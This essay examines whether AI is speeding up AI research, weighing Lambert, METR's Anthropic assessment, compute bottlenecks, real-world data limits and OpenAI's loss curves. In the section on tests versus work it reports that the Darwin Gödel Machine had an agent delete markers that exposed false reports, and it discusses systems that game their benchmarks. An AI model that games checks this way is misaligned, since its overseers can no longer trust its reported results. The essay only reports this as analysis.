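AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is already helping to improve AI, but that the process loses too much to produce a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff would require models to keep improving their successors, each improvement to be bigger than the last, and friction not to build up. Lambert expects enough friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

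Some of the friction arises because AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but that doesn't always make the model more useful to people. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that most of the difficulty in post-training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other skills. During his PhD he saw similar excitement about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but AutoML never changed his job.

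Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, 30 workers can finish it at most 7.7 times as fast as one worker, and 10,000 workers only 10 times as fast. Agents running similar models also tend to produce the same solutions. Company leaders still have to decide who gets expensive computation, though Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle.

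Losses such as duplicated work and budget fights don't by themselves prevent acceleration. Human research has them too, and estimates of r based on the growth of human staff already include their effects. Lambert's conclusion holds only if these losses are larger in AI research than in human research, or grow with each round. Copies of one model probably do duplicate each other's work more than a varied group of people would. But if better models also speed up the sequential part of the work, the limit set by Amdahl's law rises too.

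Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the loop currently gains enough to sustain itself. A 2.7-fold increase in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, those points must also raise research productivity about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% a point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if its engineers really had become four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, the increase would be only 9% a point.

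This supports Lambert's view of the recent past, especially since the researchers think the fourfold figure is too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe each extra point has been adding more than the one before. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) listed several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, computation and experiments. It did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

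### Why a shortage of experiments is different

Data and experiments limit different parts of the loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, data help turn a better learning algorithm into a more capable AI, and experiments help that AI find the next learning algorithm. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple r model leaves experiments out. If experiments matter a great deal and software progress doesn't greatly reduce the resources they need, the r model overstates the case for an explosion.

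More AI researchers could partly make up for a fixed number of chips by designing better experiments and choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this substitution can go. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated the elasticity of substitution from how the companies' mix of chips and staff changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 means extra labour can largely make up for a lack of computation, while 0 means the two work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra chips.

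Whitfill and Wu got two conflicting answers:

| What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computation | 2.58 | Labour can replace computation, so an explosion is possible if r is above 1 |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0 | Labour can't replace experiments, so a fixed number of chips holds research back |

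The answers differ because computation got much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew even faster, so an experiment at the scale of the latest model cost more each year. If such experiments are essential, software alone could set off an explosion only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could set one off too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

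Both estimates are fragile. The first fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently. For the second, they had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. If the true share changed over time, that estimate could be badly wrong. In a later paper, Cunningham, Whitfill and other economists still call the evidence on this question inconclusive.

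Even so, a shortage of experiments is more likely to stop acceleration than a shortage of human data. A thousand experiments can share one dataset, but each needs its own time on a chip. More AI researchers can also ease a shortage of data by writing new examples and building new RL environments, but they can't make chips by writing software. Each time the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of chips stays the same, the computation available to each one for experiments halves, though better experimental design might make up for this.

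Forethought's essay raises the related problem that some new algorithms help only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Davidson suggests that progress might be half as fast if companies stopped increasing the computation they use for training. That would halve r, as the compounding handicap in the table does, and he accepts that it could very plausibly block an explosion. He counts this as a limit on computation rather than data, which seems right because the company would lack the computation to use its algorithms, not a fact that only an outsider could supply.

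History may make this limit look stricter than it is. Companies have had more computation every year, which gave them good reason to look for algorithms that use it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could explain why so much past progress depended on scale. A company with a fixed number of chips and many AI researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

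## Can AI learn real-world work without being deployed in the world?

If a software intelligence explosion happens, an AI company would have systems that are superb at AI research but have never closed a company's books, managed a restaurant or driven a taxi. In Forethought's essay, Tom Davidson guesses that they would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year. Tom Reed thinks they would be bad at most of it until companies had used them throughout the economy.

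### Reed's argument

Reed's premise is that nobody, including AI, gets good at most things without practice. As evidence, he points to AI's uneven abilities. Models that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam still lost at noughts and crosses. If training raised a single general intelligence, such gaps should close, but Reed sees models improving at whatever they practise. Mechanize describes each of its RL environments as a week's work by one engineer to fix one failure in a leading model, and Reed asks whether anyone expects to reach superintelligence that way. This is good evidence about current training methods, but weaker evidence about the learner Davidson has in mind, which would need much less practice.

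Reed next claims that AI companies lack the material for this practice, because most writing about work describes it without recording anyone doing it. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. A model trained on the advice learns to write more of it, but nothing in that training checks whether the advice wins games. A programmer could fix this for Dominion by writing a simulator, but nobody can write one for negotiating with an armed group.

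Reed also gives two reasons why simulations can't replace deployment. First, AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether a new model had got better at a task they didn't yet understand. Second, some of the data depend on what customers want, which nobody knows until the customers choose. He accepts one alternative, in which an AI company recreates parts of the economy itself, for instance by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Progress would then depend on how fast the company could build and run factories.

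### Better on tests than at work

Reed predicts that an isolated system would improve much more at its tests than at real work. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Some simple statistics show how large the gap could be. Suppose an AI picks the best of many models by test score, and each score is the model's real skill plus an independent error. If skill and error both follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average,

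σ²(skill) ÷ (σ²(skill) + σ²(error))

where σ² is the variance. If errors vary as much as skill does, half of the apparent gain is real. If a typical error is three times as large as a typical difference in skill, only a tenth is real.

On these assumptions, a poor test slows improvement but doesn't stop it. It's worse if the system finds a way to cheat, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when one of its agents deleted the markers that exposed false reports. Once a system cheats, a higher score may bring no real gain. Davidson's plan to test learning algorithms on many different digital tasks would help, because errors peculiar to one task tend to cancel out in the average, but errors shared by all the tasks would remain. For example, if none of the tasks includes a customer who changes her mind halfway through, the average won't measure how well a model copes with one.

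### The appeal to Hayek

Reed calls his point about customers "basically a Hayekian point", and admits he isn't sure he understands it well. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let them respond to one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. An AI company with enough contracts and cameras might still collect a good deal of that knowledge.

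Reed makes the stronger claim that some of the data don't exist yet. Millions of people reveal their preferences when they buy one thing rather than another, and until they do, there are no data to collect. Hayek made a similar argument in a 1968 lecture on competition as a way of discovering facts. Reed credits Ludwig von Mises with an earlier version of it.

Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but his predictions are useless about five minutes into the game because the other players do things he hadn't expected.

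But human managers have the same problem. The plumbing wholesaler can't know whether builders will buy a new brand of valve until it stocks some, and it stays in business by making reasonable guesses and correcting them. An AI that could guess as well as the manager would start from the same position. Reed's argument limits how far an AI could surpass people in a market without trying things out, but it doesn't show that the AI couldn't match them.

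Calling preferences "unsimulable" is also too strong, because what people will want next year is closely related to what they bought last year. If a simulation could narrow a thousand possible products to ten, a company would still need a market trial, but a much smaller one.

### Recording people at work

Davidson proposes collecting the missing data quickly. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would produce about 333 years of experience, which Davidson rounds down to 300. This is about eight forty-year careers, so it should be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person.

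The plan relies on that efficiency. Davidson expects it because learning algorithms tend to transfer between fields, but with today's methods, 300 years might be far too little. Transformer quotes Dwarkesh Patel's suspicion that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field, although he has since come to expect much faster progress.

Three hundred years of recordings also differ from a long career, because no single recording lasts more than four months. A thousand accountants would record about 4,000 month-ends and some 330 year-ends, assuming financial years end evenly through the calendar. But the recordings would hardly ever show an accountant writing off a debt in spring and learning in winter that the customer could have paid. Skills specific to one position would also take longer to learn, because there is only one person to shadow.

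The four-month figure depends on the whole world cooperating, and Davidson gives several reasons why it might not. Many firms depend on data that their competitors don't have, and would refuse to share it. Davidson thinks an AI company could offer such a firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy than to one firm. Alternatively, the AI company could train an AI that only that firm may use. This would protect the firm but slow learning, since the AI company couldn't pool data from many firms.

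Even then, a chief executive might hold out for a better price or want to keep running the business. Firms might not trust the AI company to keep its side of the deal, staff might resist training their own replacements, and the law might delay some uses of customer data. Davidson expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, because once one firm adopts AI, its rivals will find it hard to refuse. That is plausible for software or retail, but less convincing for tax offices, courts and public hospitals, which don't have rivals in the same sense.

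Reed and Davidson disagree less here than their conclusions suggest, because recording a firm's staff and training an AI on its work are ways of gathering data from the economy, which Reed says is necessary. They disagree about how much data the AI would need and whether collecting it would take months or years. Reed also cites Herbie Bradley's point that jobs may change as AI takes over parts of them. Older recordings might then leave out the tasks that remain.

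### What a recording leaves out

A camera could show the wholesaler's bookkeeper posting a supplier's rebates a month late, but it wouldn't show why. The bookkeeper could explain while working, but people often can't describe what they do by habit, and few would think to mention a rule they have followed for years.

Patiently questioning experts can recover some of these reasons. Anthropic describes how the biologist Iain Cheeseman used to spend hundreds of hours interpreting a single kind of experiment. A PhD student, Matteo Di Bernardo, worked closely with him to learn which sources he consulted, which patterns he looked for and what made a result interesting. Di Bernardo then built those habits into a system that runs on Claude. This took an expert's time and cooperation, but not years of new observations. An AI could also question thousands of experts at once.

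It is harder to learn what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Suppose the wholesaler's credit manager lets 90 out of 100 builders pay later, and 88 of them pay. The records show that 98% of the approved builders paid, but not whether the ten rejected builders would have. An AI can learn to copy the manager from these records, but to find out whether the manager is too strict, somebody has to give credit to some of those ten and see whether they pay.

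Recording 1,000 managers helps, since some will have said yes to builders much like those others turned away. But the comparison is imperfect, because a manager who said yes may have known something the camera didn't record, such as that the builder had just won a large contract.

Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, faced a version of this problem in 2018. Its researchers trained a network to imitate about 60 days' worth of good driving, and found that imitation alone wasn't enough. Good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover. The researchers altered the recorded paths to put the car in bad positions, added collisions, and trained the network to avoid them. They could work out the results of these mistakes because it is fairly easy to calculate where a car will go, but it is harder to calculate what a rejected builder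 would have done.

### Why self-driving cars took so long

Self-driving cars are the main precedent for the claim that the world limits how fast AI can learn. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero. According to Transformer's summary of their case, driving software improved through a cycle of trial and correction similar to AlphaZero's, but took decades instead of hours because safety and practical problems limited how much it could learn from each round.

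In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says this limit has two parts. Developers have to wait for their system to meet real failures it can learn from, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Prospect reports that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, self-driving cars kept running into unusual situations. Narayanan describes a feedback loop between adoption and innovation, in which more driving exposes more rare failures, fixing them makes the cars safer, and safer cars are allowed to drive more.

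Driverless cars took more than a decade to develop, even with extensive simulation. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and the project, now called Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By then it had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation.

Part of the delay came from having to prove that the cars were safe, which takes a lot of driving however well they learn. If a car causes deaths at a rate of λ per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that its rate is below λ, a company needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

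n ≥ 3/λ, roughly

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation put the American rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show from deaths alone that they are at least as safe as human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, even if they drove perfectly. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. It would take 2,500 cars six months, but no regulator would let a company start with 2,500 unproven cars. Minor crashes happen more often and so provide evidence sooner, though they are only a rough guide to deaths.

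Waymo's robotaxi service is growing quickly. At the start of September, Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In late October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

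At that rate, a problem that occurs once in a million rides happens in California about every three weeks. A service with 1,000 rides a week would encounter it about once every 19 years. Growth therefore speeds up learning, much as Narayanan's loop implies, but the early stages are slow because few people will trust the cars.

Simulators have improved too. In February 2026 Waymo introduced one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds. It can produce camera and laser readings for events its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado. Genie learned from an enormous amount of video of things other than driving, so general data replace some of the driving data. Waymo still has to check the simulator's accuracy against real roads.

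This history is weaker evidence for the data-bound view than it seems. In 2009 nobody had the neural networks that now recognise pedestrians, so some of those years were spent waiting for better algorithms and chips. Waymo's fast expansion also suggests that most of what its cars learned in Phoenix was useful elsewhere. More recordings weren't always enough, either. Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance system by June 2025, but the company still put an employee in every car when it started its taxi service in Austin that month.

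Davidson's side points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which at 30 miles an hour is only 600 miles. But the teenager has already spent sixteen years watching how people and objects move. Society also lets new drivers on the road even though they crash far more often than experienced ones. A company that wants to run thousands of identical cars has to meet a stricter standard, even if its software learns as fast as the teenager.

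### Data that money can hurry

More money can speed up some kinds of data collection much more than others.

| What the AI has to find out | Does spending more make it faster? | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| How people do a common office job | Yes, by recording more of them | Recruiting and a few months of work |
| One firm's unwritten rules | A little | Getting permission, and the attention of the few people who know them |
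| How cars fail in rare situations | Yes, by running more cars | Earning enough trust to run them |
| Whether a newly designed protein works | Partly, by testing many designs at once | Making the proteins and testing them |
| Whether a drug slows ageing | Very little | People have to grow old |

Protein design falls in the middle. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes an experiment in which Claude designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, which used to take engineers months per target. In one set-up, Claude had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of chip time. Computation greatly shortened the design stage, but people still had to make the proteins and test which ones worked.

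Clinical trials show why adding people can't always replace waiting. The main heart trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, published in 2023, followed 17,604 people for an average of 40 months, or nearly 60,000 patient-years. With ten times as many people, the researchers could have collected as many patient-years in four months, but they would have learned only what the drug does in the first four months of treatment. Davidson's 1,000 workers have the same limitation, though it matters much less in jobs where mistakes show up quickly.

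Transformer mentions a wait of 60 years for anti-ageing drugs, and reports that both sides mostly accept such delays. Better reasoning could shorten some of them. If an AI found a blood test that predicted lifespan, a trial could measure the test result instead of how long people live, but someone would first have to show that a drug that improves the result also lengthens lives.

AI can also learn from data that took years to collect. UK Biobank has followed half a million people since recruiting them between 2006 and 2010, and an AI can study their records today. But the records can't show how people respond to a drug that no participant has taken.

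### An enzyme system found in a day

In September 2026, Anthropic's biology group provided a good example of the difference. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how Claude agents searched existing databases for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The databases held 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins, far more than people could inspect.

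*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. One agent noticed a repeating pattern "by eye" while reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

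Claude discovered the enzyme system without new observations of nature, because other scientists had already sequenced the DNA. But Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), as updated on 28 October, still describes the system's function as unknown. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce separate short pieces of RNA, but hadn't shown that the enzyme is active.

The history of CRISPR suggests that AI could speed up the part of the remaining work that involves analysing existing data. Japanese researchers noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987. In 2005 several groups found that the DNA between the repeats often matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that it helped bacteria fight infection. They got this idea by comparing sequences, which agents could now do in hours. In 2007 researchers confirmed it by exposing yoghurt bacteria to viruses and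 seeing which ones survived. That experiment needed living bacteria, but much of the twenty-year delay came from small databases and from how few people were looking.

Biologists disagree about how much of the September result was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen came across the enzymes in 2022 and studied them with colleagues for four years without publishing. Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). They had also shared unpublished work with Claude, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on it. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists couldn't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

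In an interview described in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding". He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that human knowledge and direction played a larger part than the company implied. Anthropic says the agents searched without human help, but its scientists directed the analysis that followed. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts organise it, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

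If the Copenhagen team found the pattern first, the agents' search is less original but just as impressive as a use of existing data. It would matter more if the team's unpublished work had reached the model, because the agents would then have been drawing on the team's discovery. Nobody has published evidence that this happened. Mestre still said he would stop using Claude, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Davidson's concern that firms won't trust an AI company with their data seems to apply to scientists too.

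## How much is AI already speeding up AI research, and what explains it?

Any forecast of a software intelligence explosion has to start from how much AI adds to AI research now. Until the autumn of 2026, nearly all the evidence came from AI companies' own statements. Anthropic then let METR study its internal data, and METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

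Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, could redact anything confidential. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

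### A line that gets steeper

The public part relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic hasn't released, and dated each of those from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that month (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The later rate is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15.

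The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analysed the scores, and other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

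Earlier estimates were lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documents on one recent model and at about 1.7 in those on another. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The rise could mean that progress is still accelerating, but it also shows how much the slope depends on the last few models.

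Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below twofold, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

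### Could it be a single jump?

One unusually good model can make a trend line look steeper, and Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate. It scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about 1 point above it. If the whole change came from Mythos, Anthropic had a large one-time gain and then returned to its usual pace.

A year at the new slope adds about 14 points more than a year at the old one. A jump of 5.8 points would account for roughly two fifths of that difference, so something else must explain the rest. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion from the graph, where a single jump fits the public models alone fairly well, but the unreleased models that came after Mythos scored too high for it.

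A combination of a jump and a steeper slope fits better. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matches the points quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect research raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay guesses that Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. The error bars are wide enough that the pattern might be noise.

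The jump therefore lowers the estimate without removing the acceleration. It makes a bigger difference to forecasts, because a one-time gain doesn't compound.

### Why METR credits AI, and what else could do it

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

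One model could still be larger, because computation can grow at a steady average rate while a company uses more of it on one model and less on the next. dprkay suspects something like this happened with Mythos and Opus 4.7. The training runs do seem smaller than outsiders had assumed. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer.

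Hiring is another possible explanation. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers that METR quotes, two mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. But Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025, so hiring could make the line steeper only if it sped up or brought in better recruits. Another researcher favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

The blogger nostalgebraist gives a more complete rival account in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's assessment. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains with a great deal of reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until a year later, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company has sped up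 once, and nobody thought coding agents had caused OpenAI's speedup. Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later.

This would also help explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when other developers are included, since the earlier period already contains OpenAI's speed-up. But two similar changes can have different causes, and agents were far better in late 2025 than in 2024. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist didn't see, before it made its guess of 80%. The public can't judge how much that advantage matters, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for the guess.

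The AECI series provides almost no evidence on whether gains come from algorithms or data, because a better learning algorithm, cleaner text and new RL environments would all raise the score. If Claude wrote some of those environments, AI sped up the research by supplying data, and the same scores would fit both the data-bound and the algorithm-led view. The tasks also have clear answers, so a model could gain 29 points without getting any better at work such as finding out why a wholesaler's bookkeeper posts rebates late.

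### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen its unredacted version, draws a much stronger conclusion from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two.

Capabilities grow through software and training computation. If only software progress has sped up, it must have sped up more than total growth. If software normally provides half of the growth, it has to provide three times as much as before to double total growth. If it normally provides two thirds, it has to provide 2.5 times as much.

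Software progress in turn needs both labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, with output proportional to the square root of each. If computation for experiments grows as before, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the labour speed-up may be about 10 after some months of this. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

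Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's first number. The table applies the first two steps to several possible speed-ups. It includes only the 80% that METR attributes to AI and covers cases where software provides between half and two thirds of normal growth.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace with AI's share alone | Labour speed-up this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 | about 2 |
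| 1.4 times | 1.32 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 | 4.3 to 6 |
| 3 times | 2.6 | 12 to 18 |

All four rows are within the range METR considers possible. The first two describe researchers with good tools, and the last describes a company whose staff do a year's work in a month. Cotra's essay treats the 1.9 as more or less settled, which the public evidence doesn't justify.

The calculation also assumes that extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implied that it can't. If that estimate were right, no amount of AI labour could have doubled the pace at Anthropic. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, the claim that labour can't make up for missing experiments is probably wrong, at least for now. AI could also ease the bottleneck directly by making each experiment cheaper to run.

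Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Pretraining loss is a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss, which it calls log-perplexity, of 13 base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

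A model with log-perplexity L typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−L), assuming natural logarithms. GPT-4o's log-perplexity is about 0.904, which corresponds to a probability of about 40%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, which has an even lower loss. Going from GPT-4o's level to 0.69 would take almost ten years at the old rate and less than a year and a half at the new one.

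Some of the contrast may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the graph corrects for this. If a model's errors on a file add up to 900 over 1,000 tokens, it scores 0.90 a token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well scores 0.947. That increase would hide about two years of progress at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes both problems but doubts that they account for the shape. A change of tokenizer in 2024 could make the early years look too flat, but it couldn't produce the drop in 2026.

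### Two lost years?

GPT-5.2 was barely better at predicting code than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, did better, but OpenAI didn't build on it. Loss didn't begin to fall steadily until GPT-5.3.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw thinks this explains most of the drop. gw points out that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's graph bends at the same point. gw estimates that the base model of GPT-6.2 came about five or six months after Spud, and the largest training runs usually take three or four months. That is enough time to fix the old problems, apply two years of ordinary human research, and then scale up in a few steps with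 chips OpenAI already had. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The 2022 formula for loss gives a rough check. If a developer divides extra computation sensibly between a larger model and more text, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is the amount of computation. Pretraining computation has typically grown about fourfold a year, which should remove about 19% of the avoidable loss each year. What that means for a model at 0.9 depends on how much of the 0.9 is avoidable:

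| Avoidable part of a loss of 0.9 | Expected fall in one year |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 |

OpenAI's new rate of 0.156 is inside this range, and its old rate of 0.022 is far below it. By this calculation, the slow years are harder to explain than the fast ones. The formula comes from much smaller models trained on web text, so this is only a plausibility check, but it favours gw.

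Averaging the drop over the two slow years as well gives a similar answer. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 from February to November 2026. Adding the 0.04 drop from the previous two years gives 0.16 over two and three quarter years, or about 0.06 a year. A company that had progressed steadily at that unremarkable rate would have reached the same loss.

AI agents may well have helped with the catching up by helping to fix whatever had gone wrong, but the loss figures can be explained without AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham are right that steady growth in computation should make the curve flatten, so something other than steady growth must have happened, such as a delayed scale-up or a burst of new algorithms.

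Better data could also have caused the improvement. The test measures loss on code, so adding more and better code to the training text will lower the loss without making the model better at much else. In the small experiment by Patel and Han, newer text improved efficiency more than newer recipes did, though they scored models on questions instead of loss. To separate the three causes, OpenAI would have to publish the computation used for each model and run the old and new recipes on the same text. Pachocki expects AI's big contribution to come later. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that he expects a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, with AI helping to find them.

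### What loss leaves out

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows loss falling since the first Claude model of 2023. Readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the levels, because each company tests its models on its own code and uses a different tokenizer. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic cuts each word into more tokens, which lowers the error per token.

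Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 describes a large drop in loss for the November model and a clear jump in capability over Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the company has released. OpenAI's lost years can't explain Anthropic's drop in loss, but a bigger training run, better text or better algorithms could.

Kaplan's main point is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from the article show how much that can be:

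| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
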